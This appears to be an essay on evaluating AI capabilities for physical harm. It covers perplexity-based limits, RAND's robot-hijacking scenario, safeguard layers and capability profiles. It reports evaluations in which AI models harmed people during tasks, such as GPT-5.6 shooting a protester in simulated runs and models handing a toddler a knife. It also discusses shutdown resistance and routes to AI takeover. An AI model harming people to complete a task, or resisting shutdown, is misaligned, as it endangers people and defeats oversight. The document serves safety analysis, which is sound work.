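OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which abilities to track closely. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

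Robot control probably doesn't meet all five criteria yet. A hijacked fleet of robots could do immediate harm of a new kind, but there are still few dexterous robots, and existing tests mostly measure how well robots do chores. OpenAI also has a lower tier for abilities that need more study, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Robot control would fit there, and adding it would commit OpenAI to little more than developing better tests.

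### A limit based on text prediction

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A general rule for holding models back needs some measurement to trigger it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a rule on November 30, 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

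Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

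The measure costs little to run, works on any new text, and can be used before developers turn a model into a product. It also changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark such as FrontierMath stops being informative once models solve nearly all its problems.

Perplexity is a strange way to compare AI with people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. Language models passed the human level at this task years ago without becoming superhuman at much else. Anyone setting a perplexity limit would therefore need other evidence about which abilities tend to appear at which perplexity.

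Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. That seems likely, because this training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

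Perplexity is an even weaker measure of physical ability. A model that predicts repair manuals well probably knows what order to remove the parts in, but its perplexity isn't enough to tell whether it can aim a screwdriver, how quickly it reacts when a screw slips, or whether it has a robot to control. More time, better preparation or a cheap robot arm can each let a model do more physically without changing its perplexity.

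Perplexity might still give some general warning, since models' coding and robot skills tend to rise together. But if special training caused GPT-6.2 Astra's jump in robot skill, a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still improve its models' robot control by training them in simulation.

### RAND's plan for safer robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), starts from the robots instead of the AI model. It describes a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach to illustrate the danger of a software update that puts millions of robots under hostile control. Vehicles, drones and other robots carry explosives to oil and gas tanks, while driverless vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. If robots had already taken over most repair work, there might also be too few trained people to fix the damage.

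Once someone had obtained and loaded the explosives, the rest would mostly be driving and flying, so a test based on laundry and dishwashers would be almost useless for judging whether the attack was possible.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid with three layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design, at the base | Make the robot fail safely | It moves to a safe place after a fault, and people monitor hazardous work |
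| Security, in the middle | Stop anyone from taking it over | Protection against tampering and hacking |
| Law, at the top | Encourage good designs and prevent misuse | Liability for manufacturers, safety standards, bans on weapons on civilian robots |

Researchers have neglected parts of this pyramid. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards, which matter more if the fear is of many robots being hijacked at once.

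The RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues favours specialized robots that have only the sensors, strength, joints and computing power their jobs require, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The worst case is a robot that combines high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an advanced model. The right limits also depend on the place. Vermeer and colleagues would usually allow a cleaning robot in a home or office but ban it from a military command centre.

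Specialization would probably also delay self-sufficient AI, which is likely to need versatile robots for the many obscure jobs in the chip supply chain.

But the features that make a robot dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. A family would rather buy one machine that cleans, cooks and folds laundry than three that each do one job. Vermeer and colleagues admit that there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" restrictions, which would reduce the risk without hurting economic competitiveness. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, since a manufacturer could follow the wording while defeating the purpose.

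One of their sample policies shows how easily that could happen. They suggest banning AGI from the software that controls mobile robots, and describe AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Astra doesn't meet that description, so the ban wouldn't cover it, even though it can already control robots. A ban on general-purpose models above a stated level of ability would be clearer, but it would also block some of the most promising work in robotics.

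Another suggestion is to let robots receive software updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station. This would stop a hacker from sending a false update over the air. It wouldn't help if the hacker had corrupted the manufacturer's official update, because every robot would receive it at its next charge. Limits built into the hardware, such as a motor too weak to crush a hand, are harder to remove remotely.

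### Clumsy robots can also be dangerous

A robot can hurt someone without being skilled or hostile. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) treats reliability as the central requirement, meaning that people have to be able to predict what a robot will do. In its imagined care home of 2036, humanoids carry coffee and laundry between residents. If a robot acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Some would be harmless, but in a hospital one could be fatal.

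The essay cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. If each made 100 mistakes a day, together they would make 8.2 million. Developers would have to raise reliability from 99% to 99.99% to cut that to one mistake a day per robot. A test of 100 attempts could not reliably distinguish those two levels, because a robot that is 99% reliable has about a 37% chance of completing all 100 without an error.

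Unreliability limits attackers less than it limits legitimate users. A hospital can't use a robot that fails once in every hundred movements, but an attacker with a thousand hijacked drones may not care if ten crash early.

Tests of a model's behaviour in conversation don't show how it will behave with a robot either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these results are not estimates of how often accidents would happen in real homes.

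Other models have failed in ways that look less like confusion. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated armed robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance and then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so this weakness may be shrinking in newer models.

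AI systems controlling real robot arms also rarely refused direct requests for harm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three systems explicitly refused only 22 times in 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, and 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. The article reasonably concludes that the machine needs its own limits, whatever the model has learned to refuse.

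### One score or a profile

A single score would be convenient, but it can hide the information that matters most for safety. A physical step in a dangerous plan usually needs only one route to work. Suppose an AI could complete the step with its own robots with probability $q_1$, through people with probability $q_2$ and through hacked machines with probability $q_3$. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

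$$1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3).$$

Suppose an AI could succeed by any of three independent routes, with invented chances of 0.02 using its own robots, 0.6 working through people, and 0.1 by a third route. The average is only 0.24, but the overall chance of success is about 65%. Taking away the robots would lower it only to 64%. If better screening by banks and hiring sites cut the chance of success through people to 0.05, the overall chance would fall to about 16%. It would then rise to 66% if the AI's chance of success with its own robots rose to 0.6. Because the importance of robot skill depends on the other routes, a test report needs to show each route separately.

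A useful profile could have four entries:

| Entry | What to report | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Online ability | Results in each field against a named group of experts | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Robot control | Success and accident rates on several kinds of robot, without pausing the world while the model thinks | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Access to intermediaries | The money, accounts, staff and networks available to the system | Whoever puts the system to work |
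| Usable machines | How many robots, vehicles and drones it could reach, and what they can do | Manufacturers and regulators |

Berman and colleagues provide a good example of how to test robot control. They tested the same language models on toy control problems, a robot arm, a simulated humanoid and a real robot dog, and varied how much help the models got from other control software. Evaluators could also measure how much a model helps people with physical work, as Ilie and colleagues did by giving Claude to only one of two teams programming robot dogs.

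The last two entries describe the system's surroundings, so a developer can't fully measure them before releasing a model. The same model has very little access in a chat window and much more when it manages a shop with staff and a bank account. Counting machines also takes care. Rachman and colleagues report that about 5 million industrial robots are in use, but that total would greatly exaggerate what an AI could do with them, because most deployed robots repeat a single task.

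In a 2026 research note on LessWrong, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving lists abilities and resources that people could track over time. It doesn't specify how to measure them, so the middle column gives one possibility for each.

| Indicator | Possible measurement | What it would help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | Success at unfamiliar handling tasks on real robots | Laboratory work and repairs without people |
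| Long-duration autonomy | Hours of work between human interventions | Sites that run without staff |
| Self-repair | Share of breakdowns that robots fix themselves | Self-sufficient AI |
| Swarm coordination | Number of robots one system can direct at once | Attacks on many places |
| Training data and computing power | Hours of robot practice, and computing used for robot training | Sudden improvements in control |
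| Supply chains | Output of scarce parts, such as gears | How quickly robot numbers can grow |

Self-repair may be the most informative of these for judging the risk of a lasting takeover, but it would be a late warning for other threats. Coefficient Giving points out that a system able to attack world leaders or run a biological laboratory by itself might be catastrophic long before anyone could build a robot army.

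The computing indicator has already become harder to interpret. The note cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for robot handling were trained with about 1% as much computing power as leading models in other fields, which suggested plenty of room to grow. But general-purpose models such as Astra now control robots directly, so a tracker that counted only specialized robot models would miss some of the best systems.

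### The case against profiles

A profile is much harder to turn into a rule than a single number. A law can require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70. Four entries with three levels each produce 81 possible profiles, and someone has to decide what each one requires. Two profiles may also have no obvious ranking, for example if one model is better at hacking and the other is better with robots. Companies could exploit this complexity by arguing about which profile applies to them.

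The companies' own frameworks suggest a partial solution, giving each ability its own trigger for safeguards. Astra needed stronger safeguards because of its hacking ability, regardless of its weaknesses elsewhere. But separate triggers can miss dangerous combinations, such as the mobility, dexterity and onboard computing that RAND's worst case requires in a single robot. A model with moderate robot skill also becomes more dangerous as people buy more robots, even if the model stays the same. Regulators could list a few combinations that call for extra safeguards and treat the rest of the profile as information.

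A more serious problem is that people could easily misread a low score for robot control as a low level of danger. The score doesn't measure what people and existing machines would do for the AI, and it can go out of date within weeks. To reduce the risk of outdated scores, evaluators could give the model generous time, tools and practice, publish its best result alongside the normal one, and repeat the test whenever the model gets a new body or better control software.

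Under Anthropic's policy, an early argument for a model's safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning what the model can't yet do. This is reasonable when the limitation blocks every route to the harm. Clumsiness with a robot arm rarely blocks every route, so a developer who relied on it would also have to show that no person or other machine could carry out the physical step instead.
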